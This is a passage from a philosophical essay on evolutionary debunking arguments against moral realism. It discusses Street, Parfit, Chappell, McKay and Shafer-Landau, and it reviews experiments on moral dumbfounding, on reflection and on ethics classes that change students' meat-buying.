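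One of Koon's three answers is that scientists know very little about how our epistemic norms evolved, so the case against them is much weaker than the case against moral beliefs. He does not want debunkers to depend on this, because scientists could learn more. Perhaps selection favoured epistemic norms because they helped our ancestors form true beliefs about their surroundings, or because sharing beliefs helped groups cooperate. If either hypothesis is right, selection did not favour the norms because they captured truths about epistemology itself.

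Koon's main answer is a thought experiment. Eric has just formed opinions on several difficult moral questions when he learns that he has taken Stopsucarin, an imaginary drug that distorts people's reasoning about everything normative without their noticing. He sensibly suspends judgement on those questions. A critic could object that the drug also affects Eric's reasoning about what he ought to believe, so he cannot trust the principle that led him to abandon his opinions and may as well keep them. This is plainly bad advice. Koon concludes that Eric should suspend judgement about his epistemic principles too, and that losing them does not restore his moral opinions.

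The example shows that realists cannot rescue moral knowledge just by arguing that the debunker's principles are also in doubt. But debunkers hoped to cast doubt only on morality, and the example leaves Eric unsure about every normative question. Koon even accepts that Eric cannot be rationally confident that he ought to suspend judgement. Eric also has an advantage over the rest of us, because he can read what the drug does on the bottle's label. We have nothing comparable for evolution, so to learn how it has affected our moral thinking we have to rely on a long argument with disputed premises.

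Koon's remaining answer is that most debunkers are not realists about epistemic norms. Street, for example, is a constructivist about them, so she thinks truths about what we should believe depend on our attitudes. An argument against realism would then not undermine her principles.

Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, denies that this solves the problem for Street. He thinks her papers contain two arguments. Realists can answer the one that depends on evolution fairly easily. The other raises one of the hardest problems in philosophy, how to justify trusting our most basic faculties without relying on them. Berker argues that evolution adds little to this problem, and that antirealists face it as much as anyone. Shafer-Landau makes the related point that Street never considers whether selection might have influenced her own preference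 for constructivism.

The contaminated tools objection looks like a case of Berker's old problem. Its first premise, that we can test values only by other values, would be true even if humans had no evolutionary history. Evolution matters because C2 is supposed to give us evidence that our starting values are unreliable, and the traditional sceptic has no such evidence. The less of our moral thinking C2 covers, the closer the objection comes to ordinary scepticism.

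Koon defends constructivism by replying that nobody knows which psychological faculties lead people to accept it, or whether selection influenced those faculties. He contrasts it with beliefs such as "pain makes things bad", which he thinks obviously come from our moral instincts. The distinction is reasonable, but if not knowing where a belief came from is enough to protect constructivism, it should also protect any moral intuition that nobody has traced to selection.

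## Experiments on whether reasoning changes moral judgement

FitzPatrick and Street disagree about where moral reasoning leads, but both think it affects what people conclude. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that it usually doesn't. He thinks a moral verdict mostly just appears in a person's mind, along with a feeling of approval or dislike, and that people look for reasons afterwards. If so, the mother who wondered whether to lie to the school had probably made up her mind before she thought about the other child. Her reasons might still be good, but they would not explain her verdict, and FitzPatrick's account of how people come to hold moral beliefs would rarely be true.

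Haidt accepts that people change one another's minds. He calls his model social because he thinks other people influence our intuitions much more than our own private reasoning does.

### Verdicts without reasons

Haidt's best-known evidence involves a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex while travelling abroad. They use contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and never do it again. In 2000 Haidt and two colleagues put this story and several others to 30 people, and an interviewer challenged whatever reasons they gave. If someone mentioned the risk of a disabled child, for example, the interviewer could point out that the couple had used contraception. The share of participants who thought that what Julie and Mark did was all right rose only from 20% to 32% by the end. Many of the others still condemned it but admitted that they could not say why, which Haidt called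 moral dumbfounding.

Critics replied that the participants did have reasons, and that the interviewer had dismissed them too quickly. Someone who drives home drunk has done something wrong even if he hits nobody. Similarly, you might think Julie and Mark took a stupid risk with their relationship, even though everything turned out well. Stanley et al. (2019) found that people judged such acts more harshly after the experimenters drew attention to harm that could have happened but didn't. Many of them were therefore sensitive to at least one reason, the likelihood of harm.

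Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, offered participants possible reasons for condemning the siblings, and most participants readily endorsed some of them. Only 14 had no supporting reason, and 3 of those disapproved of what the siblings did. But picking a reason from a list does not show that the reason produced the verdict. Haidt would expect people who had already condemned the siblings to accept any reason they were offered.

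McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, defend a weaker version of Haidt's finding. They point out that his study, which he never formally published, was almost the only evidence for dumbfounding for nearly two decades. They also think Royzman's team excluded too many people on the grounds that they had reasons for their judgements. They put the team's false exclusion rate at 50%, compared with under 10% for stricter criteria that McHugh had helped to develop. Some dumbfounding remained under the stricter criteria.

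McHugh and colleagues then looked for dumbfounding outside the West. Participants rated a story, read three counterarguments and then chose one of three answers: that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or that it was wrong and they could say why. Only the second answer counted as dumbfounding. The table shows what 181 Indian participants chose.

| Story | Nothing wrong | Wrong, but no reason | Wrong, with a reason |
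|---|---|---|---|
| A man steals a drug to save his wife | 27% | 11% | 62% |
| Someone pushes a person off a bridge to save five others | 23% | 26% | 51% |
| A brother and sister have sex | 40% | 18% | 42% |
| A researcher eats flesh from a corpse due for disposal | 18% | 24% | 57% |

Almost half of these participants gave the middle answer at least once, as did half of a group of 42 Chinese students. But for every story, most of the people who condemned the act said they had a reason. Dumbfounding therefore does occur, but it is much less common than Haidt's interviews suggested.

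The counterarguments themselves hardly changed the average ratings of any story in either group. In a third sample, of 253 people mostly from the Middle East and North Africa, judgements shifted more on one story, about a man who promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week and then doesn't. At first 75 people thought this was wrong, but after the counterarguments only 47 did. Perhaps people are more willing to reconsider their judgement of a broken promise than of cannibalism.

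Even a clear case of dumbfounding would not show that an evolved tendency produced the verdict. McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn to classify acts as wrong by doing so repeatedly, until it becomes a habit. People rarely discuss taboo acts, so they get much more practice at condemning them than at explaining why they are wrong. In 2016, for example, a committee of the Scottish parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, without debating its arguments. On this account, a rule can also become automatic after someone has reached it by reasoning. Similarly, most people who know that there are infinitely many primes could not produce Euclid's proof, but somebody's reasoning still explains why they believe it.

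### Strong arguments and time to think

A more direct test is whether a good argument persuades people more than a bad one. In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene ran this test using the story of Julie and Mark. Some participants read a strong argument in the couple's defence, which said that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because inbreeding harms children, and that this gives no reason to condemn a couple who used contraception. Others read a weak argument, that the couple's lovemaking added to the love in the world. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among participants who had extra time to think.

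This result looked like good evidence that reasoning can change moral judgement. If people had merely followed their feelings, the quality of the argument should not have affected their judgements, even with extra time. The strong argument was also a small evolutionary debunking argument, so the experiment suggested that such arguments can change ordinary people's minds.

This result has not replicated. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two replications, both with considerably larger samples than the original, in which Czech students either answered at once or had two minutes to reflect. In the first, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time made any difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument was slightly more persuasive than the weak one, but extra time did not increase its advantage.

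Paxton's team also reported that people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas after working through a few puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failures to replicate the paper, at least one of which concerned this result. This weakens the case for Greene and Singer's view that concern for good outcomes comes mostly from reflection. Some newer evidence even suggests that reflection makes people favour rules. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, in which thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

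*Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) describes Rehren's systematic review of experiments that either encouraged people to reflect or made reflection harder. Most of the experiments found no significant effect on moral judgement. Nearly 80% of the published studies used dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, so they provide little evidence about how people think about equality or animals.

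The "reflection" in these experiments is also brief. In *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, about 1,500 people answered moral questions either under time pressure or after an enforced delay, and their judgements did not differ significantly. On the longer questions, the hurried participants took 21 seconds on average and the others 49. FitzPatrick has in mind people who follow the standards of a developed method of inquiry, and an extra 28 seconds allows little of that, in ethics or in mathematics. The null results count against the idea that a short pause frees people from their intuitions, but they are weak evidence about what years of argument can do.

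### Which reasons move people

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, gave people moral dilemmas with two options. After choosing, participants read reasons for their choice, reasons for the other option, or both. Those who read only opposing reasons were more likely to switch than those who read only supporting ones, but the difference was small, and most people in every group kept their choice. Participants also rated the reasons on their own side more favourably.

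Sticking to a choice is not always unreasonable, since a dilemma has good reasons on both sides and a participant may have considered the opposing ones before choosing. The biased ratings are more worrying, because FitzPatrick needs people's opinions of the reasons to explain their verdicts. If people judge reasons by whether they support a verdict they have already reached, the verdict explains those opinions instead.

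Arguments are more persuasive when they appeal to something the audience already values. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, asked 375 people for their opinions on nine issues before and after reading a short argument. One argument for universal healthcare, for example, was that the American system is unfair to people who are not rich. Another was that universal healthcare would rid the country of infectious diseases and keep it strong against its enemies. Arguments from harm and fairness shifted the opinions of both liberals and conservatives, whereas arguments from loyalty, authority and purity shifted only those of conservatives.

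Street could welcome this result, because we would expect it if people can only test their values by other values. The people in this experiment changed their minds when an argument connected the issue to a value they held, and mostly ignored arguments from values they didn't hold. But the result also counts against the view that tendencies fix people's verdicts in advance. The participants' basic values presumably stayed much the same while they read a few sentences about healthcare, yet some of them reached a different conclusion. So their values limited which arguments could persuade them, but did not settle the question beforehand.

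### A class on eating meat

People's answers on a questionnaire may have little to do with how they behave, so Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, looked at what students bought. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read a philosophy article, could watch a related video and attended a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students, who did not know at the time that anyone would look at their purchases.

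The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards in the meat group, a drop of roughly one meat purchase in seven. The control group's share stayed at 52%. In the meat group, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, which covered an early version of the study, reports no sign that students went back to their old habits during the two months of monitoring.

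This is better evidence than any of the laboratory studies because it includes a control group and buying lunch is a real choice. But it is not a very hard test. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that the team chose meat partly because students' attitudes to it are variable and unstable. If a class persuaded parents to stop favouring their own children, that would be much stronger evidence that argument can overcome a strong evolved tendency.

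The video might also have changed the students' minds, by evoking disgust or pity, more than any argument did, and the researchers disagreed about this. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) investigated the question in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. In this follow-up, 730 students read James Rachels's "Basic Argument for Vegetarianism" and discussed it for 50 minutes, and half of them also watched a film with footage from factory farms. A few days later, 54% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, up from 37% before the class, and the film made no difference to this. Students again bought less meat afterwards. Because all of them had read the argument, the study can only compare opinions before and after it, and some students may have guessed what their teachers hoped to hear. Still, the result makes the film a less likely explanation for the change in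 opinion.

Rachels argues that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, that factory farming causes animals a great deal of pain, and that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason, so we should stop buying the meat factory farms produce. A student who found this convincing probably had some inclination to eat meat but concluded that she shouldn't. Her inclination did not determine her conclusion, so the study is evidence against the strongest view of evolved tendencies, which is that they determine our moral conclusions.

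Evolution may still have influenced her, because the argument depends on the belief that suffering is bad, which itself looks adaptive, as Kahane pointed out against the utilitarians. Cofnas would say that her evolved sympathy had outweighed an evolved appetite. The contaminated tools objection would then apply to her new view as much as to her old one. We can't tell from receipts whether this is right, or whether her new view is truer. A good lecture in defence of eating meat might have raised meat sales by the same amount, and that would have been equally good evidence that arguments change minds.

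### Philosophers and the order of cases

One might expect professional philosophers to judge moral cases better than students do, since they have spent years learning to ignore irrelevant details. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that philosophers once used this expectation to dismiss experiments on untrained people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested it in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* by giving philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral cases in different orders.

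Two of the cases involve a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In Switch, you can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. People who read Push first usually condemn pushing, and then tend to judge flipping the switch just as harshly. Among those who read Switch first, only about half rate the two alike, and many accept flipping the switch but still think pushing is wrong. The order shifted ratings of Switch by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and it influenced philosophers about as much as anyone else.

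The order in which the philosophers read the cases also influenced which general principles they accepted afterwards. One of these principles was the doctrine of double effect, which says that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Philosophers are supposed to use such principles to assess cases, but here their view of the principle depended partly on which case they read first. This is much closer to Haidt's picture than to FitzPatrick's.

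In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made some philosophers wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on these very issues did no better, and neither did those who said they already had a stable opinion.

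The order effect may itself be a product of reasoning. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell think that people who have condemned pushing notice that they can find no relevant difference between the two cases, and so condemn flipping the switch for the sake of consistency. Rehren and Blunden doubt this, because psychologists have several other explanations and Kumar and Campbell offer no evidence for theirs. But if Kumar and Campbell are right, the verdicts people reach by trying to be consistent depend on which case they consider first. People who begin with Push carry their disapproval over to Switch, but those who begin with Switch seldom carry their approval over to Push, presumably because their aversion to pushing someone is too strong. Reasoning would then be changing people's verdicts in the direction of their stronger feeling.

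Half a point is a small shift, and even philosophers' ratings depended mostly on something other than the order. But small shifts could matter if they lasted, since six half-point shifts in the same direction would move someone from one end of the scale to the middle. Rehren and Blunden know of no research that follows the same people for long enough to see whether this happens, or that measures how often people reason about morality in everyday life. These experiments mostly test single episodes of reasoning, whereas the abolition of slavery and other historical changes in moral belief took generations of argument. We also can't infer from an order effect whether Push and Switch really differ morally, or therefore which of the two groups of philosophers ended up closer to the truth.

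## Whether a different origin would save moral knowledge

If researchers showed that natural selection had almost nothing to do with what people believe about right and wrong, D5, the premise that evolution has thoroughly shaped our moral faculties, would be false, and Street's dilemma would no longer apply. But something must have produced those beliefs, and realists would still have to explain why it would have produced true ones.

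### Some other natural cause

Parfit argued at length that normative beliefs did not spread because they were adaptive. Chappell finds this effort baffling, because if evolution did not cause our normative beliefs, some other natural cause did. For example, a woman might believe that she ought to help strangers because her parents praised her for it, and they might have praised her because preachers had made charity respectable in their town. Her belief would owe little to natural selection, but it still would not be caused by the fact that she ought to help strangers.

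Parfit and many other non-naturalists think that moral facts cause nothing. Trees cause people to see them, which helps to explain why beliefs about trees are mostly right. These non-naturalists cannot explain the accuracy of moral beliefs in the same way. If an evolutionary history of moral beliefs is worrying because moral facts play no part in it, any other history should worry them just as much.

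Parfit wrote as though evolution and the intrinsic credibility of a belief were rival causes of our holding it, yet he also held that credibility has no effects. Chappell suggests that, on Parfit's view, people respond to credibility by having minds that dispose them to believe the right things. Natural selection or something else could have given them such minds.

Parfit therefore needed a reason to think that selection was more likely than other natural causes to give people false moral beliefs. Chappell doubts that he could have had one. Someone who set aside all her moral beliefs would have no idea which causes lead towards moral truth. Someone who kept them would observe that their cause, whatever it was, had led her to beliefs she accepts. So Parfit made his defence of realism depend on an unsettled empirical question, and answering it would not settle whether beliefs with purely natural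 causes can amount to knowledge.

The objection applies only to realists who think moral facts have no effects. Other realists think moral facts are natural facts or, like FitzPatrick, that these facts can help to explain our beliefs. If part of what makes slavery wrong is the suffering it causes, and people came to condemn it because they saw that suffering, their belief has a better origin than one that spread only because it helped their ancestors reproduce. For these realists, it matters whether selection produced our moral beliefs.

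Parfit replied in the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017) that we "cannot defensibly assume" that every possible cause of our normative beliefs would have been unrelated to their truth, because we don't yet know enough about the other causes (p. 286). Chappell answered by asking what natural cause could be suitably related to non-natural facts if evolution is not. Parfit's complaint about evolution was that we would have evolved the same beliefs whether or not they were true. But if pain were not bad and everything in nature stayed the same, parents would still comfort their children, preachers would still condemn cruelty, and people would still believe that pain is bad, because the absence of a fact that has no effects changes nothing else. The same complaint applies to every natural cause, so a non-naturalist who wants to keep moral knowledge has to reject it.

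This seems right, and it means further research could not find the sort of cause Parfit hoped for. He could say that he meant a looser relation, in which some causes lead people to true beliefs more often than others. But selection might do well by that standard too, at least in a social species whose members depend on one another.

Parfit also gave an example in which a hypnotist tosses a coin to decide whether to make you believe that incest between siblings is wrong. If you found out, he says, you could not justifiably assume that the belief was true. Chappell agrees, but thinks that you could not simply have assumed it beforehand either. You have to examine the belief against everything else you believe, and if you find good grounds for it, the coin doesn't matter. Good grounds would support the belief however it began. But people ordinarily give some weight to how wrong an act seems,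 and learning that a coin toss explains why it seems wrong is a reason to stop doing so. If the hypnotist had implanted all your moral beliefs, you would also have no moral beliefs from another source against which to examine this one.

### The clock and the lottery

Parfit thought debunkers were asking for something nobody could provide. He imagined a whimsical despot who orders people to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about the correct time. They could not do it, since even comparing the clock with the sun or another clock requires such an assumption. But their failure would not show that the clock was wrong. Similarly, we cannot show that selection led us to true normative beliefs without assuming that some normative beliefs are true.

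The analogy is a good answer to anyone who demands a proof that assumes nothing, but it is less effective against someone with evidence that the clock is faulty. If you heard that a child had been spinning the hands, you would stop trusting the clock. You could not restore your trust by reading ten past three on it and concluding that the child had happened to leave the hands in the right place.

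Street objects to Parfit on similar grounds. Parfit had argued that even if evolution led us to believe that pain is bad and that we should care for our children, those beliefs are true, so evolution did not lead us badly astray. *Does Anything Really Matter?*, Sepielli's review of the book containing Street's reply, reports that Street calls this explanation "unacceptable" because it relies on the content of a judgement to vindicate the process that produced that judgement.

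In another paper, *Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Rethink It*, which Chappell quotes from the manuscript, Street compares realists to someone who insists she has won the New York Lottery without any independent reason to think so. There are countless coherent systems of values, including those of a perfectly coherent Caligula and of someone who lives to count blades of grass. Each can say that his own system is the true one, just as realists do. Street concludes that if there are independent normative truths, we are probably hopeless at recognising them.

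Chappell replies that a lottery player must treat every ticket as equally likely to win because a chance mechanism picks the winner. No such mechanism picked the moral truth, so realists can think it far more likely that pain is bad than that it is good.

A little probability theory helps to show what this reply achieves. Let *T* be the claim that pain is bad, and let *B* be the fact that some process led you to believe it. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of *T* once you learn *B*:

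*P*(*T* | *B*) = *P*(*B* | *T*) × *P*(*T*) ÷ *P*(*B*)

If the process was just as likely to produce the belief whether or not pain is bad, then *P*(*B* | *T*) equals *P*(*B*), so the two cancel and leave *P*(*T*), the probability you started with. Someone who begins by treating a thousand value systems as equally likely to be right, and learns that such a process gave her one of them, should think hers has a 0.1% chance of being right. Someone who begins 95% sure that pain is bad should still be 95% sure. On these assumptions, an origin unconnected with the truth neither supports a belief nor counts against it. Shafer-Landau credits Kevin Brosnan with the related point that debunkers cannot calculate how likely our moral beliefs are to be false without assuming something about how likely they were to be true in the first place.

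But the same calculation would leave an alien who began 95% sure that pain is good just as confident. Debunkers will also say that our own 95% confidence comes from the psychology whose reliability is in question, so that starting from it is like reading the time from a clock whose hands a child has spun. Chappell has shown that realists can hold their view consistently, but that doesn't settle whether they should keep their initial confidence after learning where it came from.

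The lottery comparison also doesn't depend on evolution. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova points out that there are infinitely many coherent but mistaken sets of beliefs about any subject, so the comparison threatens the theory of evolution as much as it threatens morality. She therefore thinks debunkers need positive evidence of error, like the optometrist's.

Influences other than evolution could also supply such a reason. Street compares selection to a careless hypnotist who, unlike a competent history teacher, might give people beliefs about American presidents without caring whether they were true. Vavova says that any suspect influence could play the same part in a debunking argument. If historians discovered that our moral beliefs came from wartime propaganda, realists would be right to reject D5 but would still face a similar challenge.

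Vavova doubts, however, that debunkers can show that selection is a suspect influence on morality without relying on moral beliefs. They need to show that the true moral beliefs differ from the adaptive ones. They could argue that suspicion of people who look different may have been adaptive, whereas racial discrimination is wrong, but the claim that it is wrong is itself a moral belief. If debunkers forbid all moral assumptions, they can't rule out that morality is about survival, in which case selection would have led us to true moral beliefs. If they allow some, realists can assume that pain is bad and point out that selection led us to avoid it.

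Debunkers might answer that they don't need to know what the moral truth is, just as you can dismiss the fish-counter's figure for the trade deficit without knowing the right one. But you can dismiss that figure only because you know enough about fish and trade deficits to see that they're unrelated. Vavova's argument works against debunkers who won't let anyone assume even that much about morality.

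### Being lucky to have a good mind

Street allows that realists may eventually have to beg the question, but she thinks they must still explain why our minds would be reliable about morality. Chappell distinguishes two kinds of explanation Street might mean. A substantive explanation assumes particular truths, such as that pain is bad, and then shows how people came to believe them. A constitutive explanation uses only general facts about the subject matter. For example, physical objects have effects, so it is unsurprising that animals can detect them. Constructivists, who think that moral truths derive from our own commitments, can explain why reasoning from those commitments would lead to moral truths. Realists such as Parfit can offer only a substantive explanation, and Chappell thinks this is enough.

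Sepielli is not so sure. Street's demand can be met, since both her own view and our ordinary view of perception meet it. If we could not explain in general terms how people perceive objects, we would find this mysterious and become less confident in what we perceive. Sepielli asks why ethics should be different.

Chappell partly answers this by pointing out that inductive reasoning seems to be in the same position as ethics. Suppose someone takes the fact that the sun has always risen as evidence that it will not rise tomorrow. Her rule may be coherent, and we have too little in common with her to argue her out of it, but this hardly makes anyone doubt that the sun will rise. The comparison shows that we sometimes trust a way of thinking without the kind of explanation Street wants. But debunkers and realists both have to rely on induction, while nobody has to be a moral realist. A constructivist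 can keep most of her moral beliefs without leaving it unexplained how they came to match independent moral truths.

Chappell argues that constructivism is not a real option because it contradicts itself. Constructivists hold that a normative judgement is true if it survives scrutiny from the standpoint of the person who makes it. If someone's judgement that she ought to torture people survived such scrutiny, constructivism would imply that she ought to torture them. Realists believe that she ought not to, and that they ought not to either, even if they came to share her values. If their belief about her also survives scrutiny from their own standpoint, constructivism implies that it is true too, so that she both ought and ought not to torture people.

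FitzPatrick pointed out to Chappell that constructivists could avoid the objection by applying their view only to judgements about what a person ought to do in her actual, present circumstances. Chappell replies that they would then have no account of truths about other circumstances. Street accepts that she must show that realism could not survive scrutiny from any possible standpoint. That is a lot to show, so realists have some reason to hesitate before giving up their view for hers.

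Chappell's positive proposal depends on a distinction between two kinds of luck. If your mind is bad at a subject and you get an answer right by luck, you do not have knowledge. But if you were lucky to acquire a mind that is good at the subject, your right answers are no accident. He imagines lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact duplicate of the mathematician Leonhard Euler. The duplicate's mathematical ability would be a fluke, but he could still know a theorem once he had worked through its proof.

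Moral knowledge requires more than reliability. A person who automatically repeated that slavery is wrong, with no idea why, would be a poor candidate for it. Chappell's wise person understands what makes slavery wrong, so she can recognise the same wrong in cases that look different, and notice when a similar-looking case differs in a way that matters. Natural causes could produce such a person, and on his view it does not matter whether selection was among them.

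This is a plausible account of how we could have moral knowledge, but it is less help in finding out whether we do. Other mathematicians could check the duplicate's proofs, whereas Chappell accepts that there is no neutral test of whether our moral starting points are the right ones. Two societies with opposite values could both accept his theory, and each could conclude that it was the one lucky enough to start from the right values.

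### Cultural selection

Parfit makes an exception for beliefs that helped whole communities. Chappell would extend this exception to beliefs of every origin, whereas McKay's argument rules it out.

McKay argues that selection can act on anything that people reliably pass from one generation to the next, including what they teach their children. Following Matthew Braddock, he says that cultural selection favours beliefs that gain more adherents, just as natural selection favours organisms that have more offspring. The belief that contraception is immoral may spread because people who hold it have larger families. The belief that one's own group should impose its way of life on others may spread because its adherents destroy or absorb people who disagree. Even the belief that everyone should have access to education and property may owe its success to making societies richer. Moral facts do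 not determine which beliefs lead to wealth, conquest or large families.

Braddock also argues that the cultural evolution of morality was highly contingent, because so many pressures affect which ideas spread that people could easily have ended up with moral norms incompatible with ours. As evidence, McKay mentions that many people in liberal Western democracies find it obvious that women are entitled to education, opportunity and sexual freedom, but this idea does not catch on easily in many other places, even among people who think carefully about morality.

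Contingency by itself is weak evidence against a belief. Whether someone believes that germs cause disease has also depended heavily on when and where she was born, but we know that people discovered germs by methods that tend to lead to the truth. McKay uses wealth and conquest to argue that morality lacks such a history. His argument is less persuasive because people can hold a belief for reasons other than the one that made it spread. A society could grow rich because it educated girls, while its members believed in educating them for different and better reasons. McKay grants that realists may hold their considered beliefs for good reasons, but his argument concerns the intuitions they had before they began to reflect.

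He adds that cultural transmission would not help realists even if cultural selection had done little. If we inherited our norms from our ancestors, they guide us to moral truth only if those ancestors were right about morality, and our ancestors had evolved minds too. Arvan suggests that early people worked out moral norms by thinking carefully about their own long-term interests. McKay replies that such norms would reflect what people wanted, and that whether careful thought leads to moral truth is the point in dispute.

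McKay therefore concludes that our moral intuitions probably do not track the truth, whether or not natural or cultural selection has heavily shaped them.

The second half is surprising, since realists such as Shafer-Landau were looking for moral beliefs that selection had not shaped. McKay defends it with an account of how animals come to have reliable abilities. Random variation produces new ways of forming beliefs, a few of which happen to be accurate. Accurate beliefs usually help an animal survive, so selection makes the accurate ways common. Without selection, a widespread kind of intuition would be reliable only by luck. On this view, showing that selection did not shape an intuition gives us more reason to doubt it.

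A reviewer of McKay's article objected that reading, writing and doing science lead people to truths, although selection did not directly favour these abilities. McKay gives three answers. People have to learn these skills by reflecting, whereas he is talking about intuitions that come before reflection. The skills may also be refined uses of abilities that selection did favour, such as language, observation and simple arithmetic. Even if they are distinct, they are reliable only because those more basic abilities are.

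His last two answers help the realist. If a new skill can inherit its reliability from older abilities, perhaps moral intuition can too. On Arvan's account, moral thinking uses our abilities to imagine the future and to see things from another person's point of view, and neither would have been much use unless fairly accurate. For example, a girl who pushes a boy over and sees that he is hurt learns something true about him.

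McKay could answer that knowing the boy is hurt is different from knowing that his being hurt matters, and that selection never gave anyone the ability to detect that it matters. If so, the difficulty comes from the nature of moral facts and would remain whatever role selection had played. The second half of the dilemma then adds little to the problem Chappell raised for Parfit, which is how any natural cause could give people knowledge of facts that have no effects.

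The second half also needs a different kind of support from the first. McKay says he does not require people to explain why their faculties are reliable before trusting them. He claims only that selection gives them a positive reason for doubt. But if selection did not shape our moral intuitions, he loses that reason and must rely on the general claim that hardly anything else could make them reliable. As a theist, he allows one exception, which is that God could have guided evolution or given people moral insight in some other way. Realists who do not believe in God cannot use this exception, but it shows how much the argument depends on which causes of moral intuitions exist.

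### When nobody knows the origin

Realists might give up trying to show where moral beliefs came from and simply insist that debunkers have not shown it either. Shafer-Landau considers this position precarious, because debunkers can build an argument on ignorance alone. He calls it the Uncertainty Argument:

- **U1.** If realism is true, and as far as we can tell evolution has a reasonable chance of having thoroughly shaped which moral beliefs our faculties produce, then there is also a reasonable chance that those faculties are unreliable.
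- **U2.** As far as we can tell, evolution does have a reasonable chance of having shaped them in this way.
- **U3.** So if realism is true, our moral faculties have a reasonable chance of being unreliable.
- **U4.** If there is such a chance, we must suspend judgement about all our moral beliefs.
- **U5.** So if realism is true, we must suspend judgement about all our moral beliefs.

Shafer-Landau accepts U2. He considers U4 open to challenge but does not challenge it. U4 looks too strong. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that your moral faculties are no better than a coin toss on yes-or-no questions, and an 80% chance that they are right nine times out of ten. You can then expect to be right 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 82%, of the time. This doubt about your faculties gives you reason to be less confident, but not to abandon every moral belief.

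He focuses on U1. He thinks people find it plausible only because they already accept D1, the claim that if realism is true, evolutionary influence would make reliability a massive coincidence. Debunkers have not been clear about what the coincidence is supposed to be, so he examines five possible readings.

One version of the coincidence charge is that our moral beliefs are a tiny fraction of those people could have held, so they are unlikely to be true. Shafer-Landau replies that our beliefs about our surroundings are also a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and that moral fixed points, if there are any, would rule out many of the alternatives. A second version is that we would hold our moral beliefs even if they were false, but he thinks debunkers have not shown that selection influences us so completely that we cannot correct for it. Third, debunkers might say that the only confirmed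 effect of selection is to give us adaptive beliefs, which need not be true. He replies that we know false perceptual beliefs tend to be harmful only because we already trust some of what we perceive. A fourth version is that the best scientific account of our moral faculties does not imply that they are reliable. No scientific account implies that our philosophical faculties are reliable either, so debunkers who argued this way would have to distrust their own arguments. Finally, the coincidence might be that natural causes completely explain our moral beliefs, so moral facts play no part in explaining them. Shafer-Landau answers that moral facts may be causes after all, and that even if they are not, we know that 113 + 223 = 336 without numbers having caused us to believe it.

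The causal version matters most if selection turns out not to have produced our moral beliefs, because it also covers upbringing, culture, history and economics. Shafer-Landau bases his suggestion that moral facts may be causes on a comparison with the mind. Many philosophers think that a person's intentions depend entirely on her brain but are not identical with anything in it, yet her intentions still seem to cause her actions. Moral facts might depend on natural facts in a similar way and still have effects. This view is unusual for a non-naturalist, and he does not try to prove it. The comparison with arithmetic requires less, but selection favoured people who could count accurately, so debunkers can explain why we are good at arithmetic but cannot explain moral knowledge in the same way.

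Some realists try to explain why moral beliefs would tend to be true without claiming that moral facts cause anything. David Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. If he is right, selection pushed people towards a true belief when it led them to believe that survival is good. Knut Skarsaune makes a similar proposal about pleasure and pain. Philosophers call these third-factor explanations, because a third thing, such as survival, connects what selection favoured with what is valuable. The same kind of explanation could apply to beliefs of cultural origin. If societies spread norms that keep the peace, and peace is good, then it is no coincidence that those norms are roughly right.

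These explanations all assume a moral truth, so they bring back the dispute about the clock. Shafer-Landau thinks people may assume this if they have already found a flaw in the debunking argument, but not if they are still unsure about it. He compares the unsure person to someone still dizzy from spinning. She may feel that west is to her left, but this feeling cannot restore her trust in her sense of direction. She needs something independent, such as a landmark whose position she already knows. If he is right, people worried by debunking arguments cannot simply follow Chappell and keep trusting their moral beliefs.

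Shafer-Landau tentatively suggests how we could have reason to trust some moral beliefs without assuming any moral truths. We seem to know some things without observation that are not merely true by definition, for example that nothing can be red and green all over at the same time. If the faculty that gives us this knowledge also produced some of our moral beliefs, its success elsewhere would support them. It would not matter much whether the faculty came from natural selection, culture or an accident. A shared faculty would also answer the second half of McKay's dilemma, since moral intuition would rely on an ability we already trust.

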